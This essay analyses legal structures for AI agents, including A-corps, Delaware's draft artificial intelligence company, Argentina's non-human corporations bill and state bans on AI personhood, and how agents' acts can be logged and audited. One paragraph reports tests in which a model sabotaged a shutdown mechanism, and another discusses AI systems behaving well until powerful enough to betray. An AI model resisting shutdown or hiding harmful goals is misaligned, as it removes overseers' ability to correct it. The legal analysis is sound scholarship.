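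AI agents can evidently respond to some penalties that are quick, visible and well aimed, but lawsuits are rarely quick. If Calder sues over the false post and wins two years later, the agent that Norwood told to keep the factory supplied through one winter will have finished its task long before. The threat of a judgment might still influence an agent with a continuing job and a budget to protect, the kind Arbel and colleagues have in mind. None of these experiments tested a penalty that a court might impose years later.

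The entity must also have enough to lose. Suppose that skipping a precaution saves an amount G and creates a probability q that a court will award damages D against an entity with assets A. The entity can't lose more than it has, so the threat deters a purely calculating agent only if

q × min(D, A) > G

Suppose checking public posts costs $5,000, and skipping the check creates a 5 percent chance of a $400,000 judgment. For an entity with $500,000, the expected loss from skipping is $20,000, so the check is worthwhile. An entity with $60,000 can lose only that amount, so its expected loss is $3,000 and the agent does better by skipping the check. In this example, the entity needs more than $100,000 for the threat of a judgment to make the check worthwhile.

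*Superintelligence and Law* contrasts sanctions with designing agents to treat the law as binding in itself. Such an agent would comply even when it faced no penalty, which would help most where lawsuits are slow or the entity has few assets. But this approach depends on training, and Arbel and colleagues doubt that training methods will ever reliably give agents the goals humans intend. A legislature could reasonably encourage both approaches.

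### Why a sanction needs a stable target

Arbel and colleagues explain the fourth step with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either of them does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, Anna may confess to Betty's crimes, or give Betty her own money to keep it from their victims. The law would then have to punish both twins to deter either.

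*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that punishing a whole AI model would penalise "innocent" instances of it, while an agent that faced punishment could copy its information elsewhere. Leibo and colleagues say AI systems lack "identity friction", the difficulty of changing or shedding an identity, which helps to make humans accountable.

It isn't clear which copies, if any, an agent's behaviour tends to protect. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the researchers told them that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. This is weak evidence that the existence of other copies affects how some models behave, because the message also mentioned permanent shutdown. It doesn't show that all copies of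 a model act as one.

### How an A-corp would work

The fifth step applies the law to a company, so nobody has to work out which copies belong together. An A-corp would have the usual legal capacities of a company. Its founders would have to disclose its human owners, and a change of ownership would take effect only once publicly recorded.

Suppose Norwood's founder sets up an A-corp to buy parts and puts $500,000 into it. The A-corp has a unique number and a secret digital key, and the founder gives the key to a manager agent. Any agent that holds the key can spend the A-corp's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager agent can also issue tokens with narrower powers. One sub-agent might compare suppliers but not buy anything, while another could place orders of up to $10,000 until the end of the month. Calder's software would check the digital certificate on each order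 against a national registry, which could also list the limits.

This resembles the delegation tokens that South and colleagues propose, but the token would bind a company with its own assets. Calder would not need to know which sub-agent placed an order, or whether it still existed. An order with a valid certificate would be the A-corp's order, and the A-corp could not argue that a sub-agent exceeded its role. The signatures would also leave a record of which agent authorised which. This arrangement would help with Calder's unpaid invoice, because Calder could sue an identifiable company that started with $500,000.

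It would help less with the false post, because under the proposed rule an act legally counts as the A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's certificate. That works for contracts, because a seller can insist on seeing the certificate, but an agent that defames a supplier or breaks into a network can leave it out. Calder would then have to find another way to trace the post to Norwood.

By default, the founder would have limited liability and could lose only the $500,000. Arbel and colleagues would keep the usual exceptions, so a court could make the founder pay if the A-corp had too little capital, its money was mixed with the founder's personal funds, or it was a cover for fraud. A founder who ordered the wrongful act, or who negligently created the AI system that caused the harm, could also be personally liable. Arbel and colleagues are willing to consider stricter rules, including unlimited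 liability, if experience shows they are necessary.

### Whether A-corps would become coherent actors

An A-corp could provide thin identity without thick identity, because a court can seize a company's money whether or not the agents inside it share a goal. Arbel and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that incentives and selection would turn A-corps into coherent actors without anyone designing them that way.

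The incentives come from control of the key. If the manager agent gives broad powers to an agent with different goals, that agent may spend the A-corp's money on those goals. The manager cannot go to court over this, because the law doesn't recognise it apart from the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other told to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul agent holds the key, it might at first let the Copenhagen agent only research cars to the airport, then give it more powers as it proves reliable. Agents with quite different goals could still do minor jobs in return for using some of the A-corp's resources.

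Manager agents will sometimes misjudge other agents, but Arbel and colleagues expect selection among A-corps to correct this over time. An A-corp whose managers had conflicting goals would waste its money, lose access to computing power and close. The A-corps that survived would tend to be those whose managers shared a goal.

Ordinary companies with severe internal conflicts do fail, which gives this idea some support. But bankruptcy removes companies that run out of money, which aren't always the ones that break the law. A coherent A-corp that profited from undetected fraud would survive too. Each failure might also leave suppliers like Calder unpaid.

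A more basic difficulty is that the money ultimately belongs to the human owner. If an agent's goals include protecting the owner's money, an ordinary judgment against the owner should already deter it. If the agent has other goals, the owner has good reason to take the money out of its reach. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that such an owner might withdraw all the assets and close the company. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might instead let its agents spend some of the assets on their own goals, as a kind of salary.

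It's hard to see why Norwood's founder would agree to this for a purchasing agent. The direct incentive therefore seems most plausible for agents that run a business for years with little interference, and weak for agents that do short tasks for one company. Even if this part of the theory is wrong, A-corps could still hold money for victims and link agents to their owners.

### Why Arbel and colleagues want a mandate

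Some businesses would use A-corps voluntarily. Limited liability would attract owners, and suppliers that sell on credit would prefer a buyer with assets in its own name. But Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to fail in four situations. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle can't ask for its certificate beforehand. An agent may present false credentials. Some counterparties, such as money launderers, want to stay anonymous themselves. Others would rather not know whom they are dealing with, because checking is expensive and a business that hasn't checked can claim ignorance.

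They would therefore require A-corps and credential checks for economically significant actions. A lighter version would apply only to areas such as finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and driving. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, criticises Argentina's 2026 bill for automated companies because it lacks registries, keys and disclosure of owners. Without these, a victim may be unable to find the right defendant.

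These are good reasons to make agents identifiable, but most don't require A-corps. The injured pedestrian could also find out whom to sue from a register that linked the vehicle's software to its deployer. Any extra benefit of a separate company comes mainly from its assets, but Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to have varying amounts of capital. Leibo and colleagues suggest a remedy based on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an enslaved person managed and that capped the owner's liability. Under their "digital peculium", the law could require AI agents to have registered capital or insurance to cover damage they might cause.

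### Delayed betrayal and the loss of human power

A common worry in AI safety is that an AI system might behave well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly. An A-corp could help it gain that power by giving it a lawful way to accumulate money. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents with such goals would seek resources anyway, and that courts can at least see and confiscate what an A-corp owns. They add that a legal route to resources makes breaking the law less attractive, and that A-corps that benefit from trade would have a reason to help stop any that turned against the legal order.

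These replies are reasonable when a single A-corp misbehaves and courts can still reach its money. They are less convincing if thousands of A-corps run on the same model, because a flaw in it could affect them all at once. Arbel and colleagues partly recognise this and suggest that governments could require more variety in how developers train their models.

A slower danger is that A-corps would stay within the law and come to own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues argue that governments could then tax the A-corps and give the money to people who had lost their jobs, or to everyone. They point out that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to a few AI companies. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors, or let A-corps grow only if they had a good record.

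The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned that corporate personhood would hand AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog replies that AI agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration and revocable credentials would let the law control them. That control would depend on governments still being willing to revoke the credentials of companies their economies had come to depend on. Existing companies already spend heavily to influence politics, and the basic design of an A-corp would not stop it from doing the same.

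### The charge that AI persons would shield people from liability

In 2017, the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against this the same year, warning that people would use artificial persons to escape the consequences of their own conduct and that a robot with no money could not be held to account. Their examples included the International Tin Council, an organisation of states that ran up debts while trying to control the tin market. When it became insolvent, its creditors could not recover their money from the council or, in the English courts, from its member states.

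The objection is still influential. *Operational Agency* calls such a liability shield the primary risk of AI personhood. Chesterman (2026) adds in *From Slaves to Synths?* that the comparison with companies fails because investigators can ultimately trace a company's decisions to humans, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its creators.

Arbel and colleagues' partial answer is that an A-corp must have human owners, who would lose their investment and could be personally liable for their own wrongdoing. Arbel and colleagues also argue that making owners pay for harm they could not have prevented would deter nobody. But making them pay would compensate the victim, and it might lead some owners to use fewer agents or buy insurance.

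The objection is mainly to limited liability, and an A-corp can have a certificate, a registry entry or its own assets without it. Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly as a way to encourage adoption, but that reason would largely disappear if the law made A-corps compulsory. Making them compulsory and holding their owners fully liable would meet much of the criticism. Chesterman thinks legal systems should not make AI systems persons at present, but he would accept corporate structures for them if necessary, provided that any limit on liability was transparent and followed the ordinary rules for companies.

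### Brensing's two-company structure

*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (Brensing, 2026) proposes an alternative that uses two ordinary companies. An AI system would run the daily business of an operating company, which could own assets and make contracts. A human-controlled holding company would own and direct the operating company, bear ultimate liability, and could veto its decisions or shut it down. Serious violations, such as breaking criminal law, would automatically suspend the AI system's control. An A-corp's owners, by contrast, would normally leave management to its agents.

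Brensing presents the holding company as an answer to Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, because a human-controlled company would remain liable. That is an improvement only if the holding company has money. If it is also a limited company with few assets, Calder might sue both companies and still collect nothing, unless a court pierced the corporate veil and held the owners liable. Brensing relies on courts to do this when people use the structure to evade their obligations. Annual independent audits and quarterly public reports would make such abuse easier to detect.

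The operating company would also have to spend half its net profits on research, legal initiatives and political advocacy, including advocacy for the possible recognition of artificial entities. This is odd in a design meant to keep AI systems under human control, because a company run by an AI system would be paying to campaign for the legal status of AI systems.

Brensing is developing a pilot with a limited company in Cyprus, where one company can serve as another's director. The pilot doesn't require a new kind of legal person, because the operating company, though run by an AI system, is legally an ordinary company.

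## Laws that permit, create or forbid legal status for AI

Brensing's two-company plan keeps a human-controlled company above the one the AI system runs. Some lawyers think American law already allows a company with no human above the software. Officials in Delaware and Argentina want to create companies for AI agents to run, while several other American states have forbidden AI personhood.

### Software in control of an ordinary company

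Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that a person could leave a limited liability company (LLC) under the control of software. An LLC's owners, called members, can arrange its management almost as they like through a private contract known as the operating agreement. Bayern's method has three steps:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
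2. That person adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a certain program decides.
3. The person withdraws, leaving an LLC with no members.

The program would still not be a legal person, but it would control one, and through it could own property and make contracts.

The third step is the doubtful one. Under the uniform act that many states base their LLC law on, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern treats this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override, and suggests that if it can't, two LLCs could own each other. The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that Bayern misreads the statutes. Scherer is probably right about what a court would decide, since legislatures wrote these laws for companies with members. But a court would rule on this only if somebody challenged the company, and an LLC that pays its bills might go unchallenged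 for years.

Corporations are a less promising route because, as Arbel and colleagues note, Delaware requires their directors to be natural persons. GovTech reported that Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, doubted that an AI agent could start an LLC, because the state's rules have various "human touches" built in. Her objection does not apply to Bayern's method, in which a human starts the company and then leaves.

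Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted Bayern's argument in a 2018 article, *Algorithmic Entities*, and found it alarming. LoPucki expected companies without human controllers to do best in crime and terrorism, where their advantage over companies run by people would be greatest. The threat of prison does not deter software, and a program could trade under a company's name without revealing that no human was in charge. LoPucki also doubted that governments could stop such companies. American states often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move to another jurisdiction by filing papers. Jurisdictions compete for registration fees, so one that banned software control would lose business to one that allowed it.

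The prediction about crime is hard to assess, because a criminal's AI agent could use a stolen identity instead of forming a company. LoPucki's point about competition between jurisdictions looks stronger now that governments have begun to advertise for this business. The A-corp would address concealment by requiring identifiable human owners, but another jurisdiction could still offer a similar company without that requirement. Businesses would then have to refuse to deal with the foreign version, which is one reason Arbel and colleagues want a legal duty to check credentials.

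### Europe's "electronic persons"

The European Parliament's 2017 proposal for "electronic persons" was mainly about compensation. In a resolution on robotics, the Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several options, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, this status for the most sophisticated robots. The resolution had no legal force, because normally only the Commission can propose EU legislation.

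More than 150 experts signed an open letter against legal personhood for machines in 2018, and the European Commission never pursued the idea. In 2019, an expert group advising the Commission concluded that the law did not need to make machines legal persons, because existing persons could be held responsible for the harm machines caused. By 2020 the European Parliament had changed its position and agreed. Insurance or a fund could compensate victims without the new status. The EU instead extended product liability to software.

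### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware's proposal began with a legislative resolution in 2025. The state's AI commission was to draft legislation by January 2026, according to Delaware News. The commission set up a subcommittee to design a regulatory sandbox for AI agents in corporate governance, which is a supervised trial that exempts participants from some rules (Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission, 2025). The result is a 36-page draft dated 2 June 2026. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026) would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC.

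The draft is not law, and no legislator had introduced it by 19 November, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). Spotlight Delaware, a local news outlet, expects it to be introduced in 2027. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would then need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house to pass.

An AIC would be a legal person separate from its single owner, called its member, and would have an AI agent as its manager. The AI agent would not become a legal person in general, but the draft counts it as a "person" for the purpose of serving as manager and makes it "an agent of the AIC". Making it an agent reverses the Restatement's rule that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense.

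The draft would prevent both versions of Bayern's scheme, because an AIC without a member would dissolve and one AIC could not be the member of another. No clause expressly stops an AIC from buying the ordinary LLC that owns it, but a court could dissolve an AIC that acted outside its stated purpose.

A committee would decide which companies could take part. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each participant would have to finish its test within 24 months of receiving a registration number. Participants could ask for exemptions from particular Delaware rules, but criminal and consumer protection law would still apply in full. The state agency responsible for a rule could veto an exemption from it. Two members of the state's AI committee told Spotlight Delaware they could not predict which rules applicants might want to avoid.

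Under the draft's definitions, an AIC could test its business only with "entities", a term that excludes individuals, so it could not sell to consumers. A shop like the one that opens Quinn's article, which an AI agent called Luna manages in San Francisco, apparently could not take part. The definitions also require the applicant to be an entity formed in Delaware. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that the member can be a person or an entity. The draft's company provisions do allow individuals, but its sandbox provisions override them.

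The second restriction means the member will usually have limited liability of its own. Suppose Norwood forms a Delaware subsidiary, which forms an AIC to buy parts. If a court lets Calder collect from the AIC's member, Calder can collect the subsidiary's money but not Norwood's. The applicant has to prove that it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but only the AIC has to stay adequately capitalised afterwards.

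### The capital test and the owner's liability

An AIC must be able to continue in business, pay its debts as they fall due and have enough capital for what it does. It must also meet two numerical conditions. If A is its total assets, L its total liabilities, C its cash and similar holdings, and M a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, then

A > L + M and C ≥ M

L includes contingent liabilities, such as a lawsuit that the AIC may lose. The draft does not give a figure for M.

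Suppose M is $100,000, and the AIC has $450,000 in cash and owes Calder $200,000 for valves. The AIC passes the test because its cash exceeds $300,000, the sum of M and the debt. Whether the member can be held liable then depends partly on when the AIC met this test and partly on the member's own behaviour.

| Situation | What it means for the member |
|---|---|
| The AIC had adequate capital when it acted, and the member did nothing wrong | The member does not owe the AIC's debts |
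| The AIC lacked adequate capital when it acted | A claimant can argue that the AIC was merely the member's instrument or agent |
| The member used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law" | The member is liable |
| The member caused or allowed business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose | The member is liable |
| The member took money out, knowing that this left the AIC with too little capital | The member must repay the excess |
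| The member committed a wrong of its own, such as negligently configuring the agent | Ordinary law still applies |

The draft's exception for wilful violations includes conduct that the person "should have known" was of a kind the law prohibits, which is closer to negligence than to deliberate crime. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) describes the exception too narrowly, as covering "a deliberate crime".

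The draft also requires the member to put in more money whenever this is necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and a creditor of the AIC can enforce that duty. This could matter more to creditors than any of the exceptions above. Suppose one of the AIC's sub-agents publishes the false statement about Calder's valves, and Calder wins a judgment for $400,000. The AIC now owes a total of $600,000 and needs more than $700,000 to pass the test again, so the member would have to add over $250,000. Calder could then collect everything it was owed, whereas without this duty it would be $150,000 short.

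Read literally, this makes the member cover the AIC's losses, which limited liability is supposed to prevent. Another clause protects the member from liability for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to reconcile the two clauses. It might hold that the member owes the contribution to the AIC and not to Calder, but that would make little practical difference to the member. The member might also dissolve the AIC before the judgment, and the draft leaves it unclear whether the duty to add money would continue after that.

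John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer and the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that the incentive for joining the sandbox is the chance to test an autonomous company with a liability shield. The drafters therefore seem unlikely to have meant the contribution duty to be unlimited. If legislators want owners to replace lost capital, they should state how much and for how long.

Other protections for creditors are more conventional. An AIC could not pay its member if that would leave it with too little capital, and a creditor could ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an undercapitalised AIC. An AIC could buy insurance, but no clause requires it to.

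### When an AIC's contract would bind it

The June draft does not state when an order placed by the AI agent becomes the AIC's order, so the answer has to be inferred from several clauses. The AI agent manages the company's business and is legally its agent. The AIC can do whatever is necessary or convenient within its statement of purpose, and ordinary legal principles apply to anything the draft does not cover. The usual rules on actual and apparent authority would therefore seem to apply. The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, claims that a contract would bind the company only if the agent's compliance system could prove that the agent had authority, but the draft contains no such condition.

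Suppose Norwood's AIC has the stated purpose of buying pump parts, and its agent orders $6 million of valves. The order is within that purpose. If the operating agreement caps orders at $200,000 but Calder never received a copy, the AIC is probably bound, because Calder had no reason to know about the cap. If Calder did receive a copy, the draft would treat Calder as knowing the cap. It would also treat Calder as knowing everything in the AIC's public filings, including the statement of purpose, so Calder could not safely sell the AIC anything other than pump parts.

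Calder would then have a binding contract with a company that has $450,000. Whether the member had to pay more might depend on when a court measured the AIC's capital. The AIC passed the test just before the order, but immediately afterwards it arguably had too little capital for a business that places $6 million orders. The draft refers to capital "at the time" of the act, which does not settle whether to measure it before or after the order.

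The draft is clearer about what an AIC knows. The court in *Quoine* had to work out what a programmer believed. Under the draft, the law would presume that an AIC knows every fact its agent possesses or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". It would also presume that the agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, much as Ayres and Balkin recommend. If Calder's own salesperson were an AIC's agent, and its data showed that Norwood was a tiny firm, Norwood could argue that the seller knew about the mistake.

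These presumptions would also help with the false post if Calder had to prove that the agent knew it was false, as a public figure may have to. The law would presume that an agent with the inspection report in its files knew this. The phrase "can derive" may go too far, because a model trained on much of the internet can derive many facts that it would never consider while buying valves.

### What changes for Calder

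The first improvement for Calder is that it would know whom it was dealing with. Before any dealings, an AIC must disclose the name and contact details of the participant behind it, its registration number, the existence of the liability shield and the date when the test should end. It must also have a registered agent in Delaware that serves more than fifty other companies and keeps a staffed office, so a mailbox would not qualify. These rules would have helped CSX, which sold railcars to a man with a borrowed email address.

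The disclosures do not include how much money the AIC has. Calder would have to ask, or work out what it could from whatever minimum the Secretary of State had set. Calder would also accept, by going ahead with the sale, that any dispute about it could be brought only in the Court of Chancery. That court sits without a jury and may be far from Calder's factory.

Outsiders who never trade with the AIC would gain less. A company that it defames, for example, would receive no disclosures and may not know that an AIC was involved. The draft requires applicants to describe the risks to such outsiders, but gives them no special remedy. It is also unclear whether the liability shield fully applies to their claims, because the required disclosure describes it as applying "solely in connection with a transaction", whereas the liability clause covers every debt of the AIC. The draft also has no rule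 for sub-agents.

The Innovation Attorney also questions whether courts in other states would respect the shield when one of their own residents sued. American courts normally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its owners' liability. They developed this practice for companies with human managers, and a judge in another state might decline to extend it to an AIC.

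### Records and supervision

Applicants would have to swear that they accept four conditions of supervision:

- They will give the state all relevant records for audit on request.
- They will promptly report adverse events, as the committee's rules define them.
- They will file periodic reports.
- They have the technical and operational ability to terminate the AI agent when the test ends, or sooner if the state withdraws its permission.

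The application must also describe the emergency measures for stopping unauthorised activity, but the draft does not require anyone to test them before the AIC begins trading.

The manager must record every action it takes, which should give Calder much better evidence than it has against Norwood today. Participants must keep their records for at least two years after leaving the sandbox. But some claims against a dissolved AIC would remain open for three years after it published a notice of dissolution, so a claimant who sued in the last year might find that the company had lawfully deleted the evidence. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment, and it has no clause on unfinished claims.

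Records that participants give to the state would not be public. Officials could share them with other agencies, foreign regulators and grand juries, but not with a supplier deciding whether to trust an AIC. Calder could still demand records directly from the AIC in a lawsuit. But journalists and researchers would find it harder to judge whether the experiment is working, since the committee could choose what to publish in its interim reports and would owe a final report only after the last test had ended. Some secrecy is reasonable because applicants must reveal business plans and security measures, but there is less reason to keep reports of adverse events secret.

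### Norm Ai, state revenue and Congress

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that AI agents will trade whether or not the law provides for them. They say a legal entity would give claimants a defined party to sue. If the United States doesn't offer one, they expect the business to move offshore, onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, told its June meeting that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was already giving AI agents access to its trading platforms.

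Nay is the founder of Norm Ai, which sells AI compliance software and leads the public-private partnership developing the framework. The Next Web points out that the proposal's public advocates are the official who would run the scheme and the founder of a company that helped design it. According to The Innovation Attorney, Norm Ai's software checks an agent's actions against the limits of its authority and keeps a record, which could satisfy the draft's logging duty. Norm Ai could then profit from a rule it helped to shape. That is a good reason for legislators to get independent advice on how an AIC should comply, though it doesn't make logging a bad rule.

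The draft gives the Secretary of State a lot of power. She would set the minimum capital, recommend which applicants to admit, chair the committee that decides on admission, and choose two of its ten voting members. She could also suspend a participant, whose appeal would go to the same committee. Nobody could appeal the committee's decisions to a court. Another voting member would be the Chief Justice, or someone acting in that role, even though the Chief Justice's court hears appeals from the Court of Chancery.

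Delaware also has a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring it more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new kind of company would be "a huge benefit to our state's revenues". Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so a few dozen test companies would add little to the budget, but 200,000 permanent ones would bring in $200 million. LoPucki's warning about competition applies, although the draft's capital test and disclosures suggest that Delaware is not simply offering the weakest rules it can.

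James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, on 26 October to ask for documents about safety assessments and industry's involvement. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports his warning that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives. The governor's office was reviewing the letter. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, says in the article that the liability shield is too generous and insufficiently justified.

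Baker's second point is the stronger one. Patibanda-Sanchez and Nay give good reasons for making AI agents identifiable and backing them with money, but not for protecting the owner too. Norwood can already get limited liability by having a subsidiary run its purchasing agent. An AIC mainly adds permission for the agent to be the legal manager, plus duties that an ordinary subsidiary would not have, so few companies may apply.

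### Argentina's companies without human shareholders

In June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, called for "non-human corporations" operated by AI agents or robots. He made the proposal in a *Financial Times* article written with help from Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation. These corporations could have human shareholders but would not need them, according to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*. Milei also promised low taxes and no regulation of AI.

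This would be a large change for Argentina. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains that the country's present law does not provide for a company without persons, who must be either humans or legal persons that humans represent. The bill would replace company legislation from 1972 and recognise decentralised organisations, which typically take decisions through software on a blockchain. QOSHE's *Milei looks to lay the foundations to create 'non-human companies'* (2026) reports that the government had sent the bill to Congress by 9 June.

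Shareholders usually don't owe an ordinary company's debts, but they still matter to its creditors because they supply the capital and can replace a manager who wastes it. Argentina's present law also allows courts to hold shareholders, and others who control a company, liable when they use it to break the law or defeat other people's rights.

If an AI-run company had no shareholders, Calder could seek payment only from the company's own assets and from the person who set up or controlled the software, if it had a claim against them. A court might treat that person as the controller if the new law keeps the present rule. But the person might be hard to find because the bill does not require companies to disclose their owners, an omission criticized in the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Delaware's draft, by contrast, dissolves an AIC as soon as it has no member.

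Calder could protect itself by refusing credit to such a company or asking for a guarantee from someone with money. Victims who never chose to deal with the company could do neither. QOSHE's *Milei's proposal to allow 'non-human corporations' run by AI causes concern* reports objections from politicians and technology experts in Argentina. Supporters see the plan as a way to attract technology investment, and it might well work, but the businesses with the most to gain from a company with no owners include those that expect to leave debts unpaid.

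### States that forbid AI personhood

Idaho was early to forbid legal personhood for AI. Under its 2022 statute, "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood" in the state. North Dakota followed in 2023 by changing its general definition of a person, which now "does not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object". Utah's 2024 law applies to public bodies, which "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" a list of things including artificial intelligence, land, weather and plants.

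As these lists suggest, the bans were largely a response to campaigns for the legal rights of nature. In Utah, campaigners had wanted legal rights for the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Supporters of the bans wanted to reserve personhood for humans and the organisations they form. The statutes list AI among many other things and contain no rules on who should pay for an AI agent's mistakes.

Later bills focus on AI. In 2025, Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced a bill in Ohio that would declare AI systems nonsentient and forbid them to own property or marry. It would also make people and companies responsible for harm their systems cause, which addresses the worry that a company might blame its software. The older bans help with that worry too, although a tribunal rejected Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot without needing such a statute.

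Critics of the bans point out that forbidding AI personhood may not stop an AI system from running a company. North Dakota law still treats an organisation as a person, and an LLC remains an organisation even if its members follow a program's decisions. Utah also refuses to recognise AI as a person, but a 2023 act gives legal personality to decentralised autonomous organisations, whose members can leave many decisions to software. Quinn notes that several states have similar laws.

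The bans could affect who holds office in a company. If a state's LLC law requires a manager to be a "person", an AI agent cannot be one. The members can get around this by appointing a human who signs whatever the agent proposes, but that still leaves someone who can be found and sued for their own wrongdoing. Claggett's bill would go further and bar AI systems from serving as a company's officers, directors or managers, though it would apparently still allow a human in those roles to always follow the software's advice.

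A ban in one state also has limited effect on companies formed in another. Suppose Norwood is based in Utah and uses a Delaware AIC to buy valves from a Utah supplier. The company is the legal person, so a Utah court could let the supplier sue it without giving the AI agent any legal status. But the court might not accept the clause that counts the agent as a "person" when it acts as manager. If the court refused to recognise the AIC at all, the supplier might be able to sue the member directly and avoid the liability shield. The ban could then make the AIC less useful to Norwood and safer for its suppliers.

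## Whether an agent's acts can be traced and audited

A Utah supplier that is free to sue an AIC's owner would still have to prove what the AI agent did, as would a claimant who found a deployer through a register. Liability, registration and a separate legal entity all depend on a defendant whom the claimant can find and a record that a court can read.

If a human buyer had caused Calder's losses, Calder's lawyers could question the buyer under oath and demand the buyer's emails. An AI agent can't testify and has no files of its own. It may explain its actions if asked, but the explanation is more output from the same model and may be wrong. An auditor therefore depends on what the companies involved chose to record, and on whether the law makes them hand it over.

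### What an audit has to establish

Suppose Calder has traced the false post about its valves to Norwood and wants to reconstruct how the post came about. Several companies hold the records it needs, including the host, which runs the agent as a service, and tool providers, which run outside services the agent uses, such as a search engine.

| What Calder has to establish | Record that would show it | Who probably holds it |
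|---|---|---|
| Which agent published the post | The account's login and posting history; any agent identifier | The trade website |
| Who instructed that agent | The employee's instruction to the purchasing agent, and that agent's message to the sub-agent | Norwood as principal; the agents' hosts |
| Whether it had authority to post | Permissions, approval settings and delegation tokens | Norwood, or a consultancy that deployed the agent for it |
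| Which model it used | The model's version and settings on that day | The host; the model's developer |
| Where the error came from | The search results and documents that the sub-agent read | The tool provider; the host |

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which came out earlier in 2024 than *IDs for AI Systems* and has the same lead author, Alan Chan, defines "visibility" as information about who is using AI agents, where, why and how. It examines three ways to get this information: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Monitoring can stop bad behaviour as it happens, while logs let an investigator reconstruct it later. A host can monitor an agent without keeping logs, just as a messaging app can delete an abusive message without saving the conversation, but an investigator may then have no record of anything the monitoring missed.

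The host is usually the best source of records, because everything the agent receives and produces passes through its systems, while a tool provider sees only the requests to its own service. But some hosts offer business customers contracts under which they store little or nothing. Some of these contracts rule out logging inputs or outputs, and Chan and colleagues cite one from Google under which logs were kept for 72 hours. If Calder heard about the post from a customer a week later, such a host would have no logs to provide.

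Norwood's own records are less reliable than a host's because Norwood is the likely defendant and could edit them. The trade website has little reason to alter its records, but they would not contain Norwood's instructions.

An auditor also has to combine records from different sources. Norwood's sub-agents ran on a different developer's model, so the logs may be split between hosts. In 2024 there was no established way to tell when an agent had created a sub-agent. Chan and colleagues add that logs may have to be kept long after the agent is gone, because some harms appear late.

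If someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, no hosting company has a log of what it does. A company that rents out computers might notice a very large group of agents from the computing power they use, but nobody is likely to notice one agent on a laptop.

A complete log of an agent can amount to a detailed record of its user, which is a good reason not to keep everything. Chan and colleagues suggest matching the amount of logging to the risk. Investigators might normally see only statistics or records without names, and get identifiable records after showing a compelling need. This would suit Calder, which needs only a few days of one company's records.

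### What the law requires companies to record

A court can only order a company to hand over records that exist. The clearest duty to create them is in the EU's AI Act, which, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed the rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to start that August. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, where the logging duties are. The new dates, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), are:

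- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already covers

Even then, Norwood's purchasing agent would probably fall outside the high-risk list. The six-month minimum is also short compared with the time limits for lawsuits. Most American states, for example, allow one to three years for a defamation claim. A company that expects to be sued generally has to preserve evidence, but Norwood may not know that a sub-agent defamed anyone until Calder discovers it. By then, Norwood could have deleted the logs without breaking any rule.

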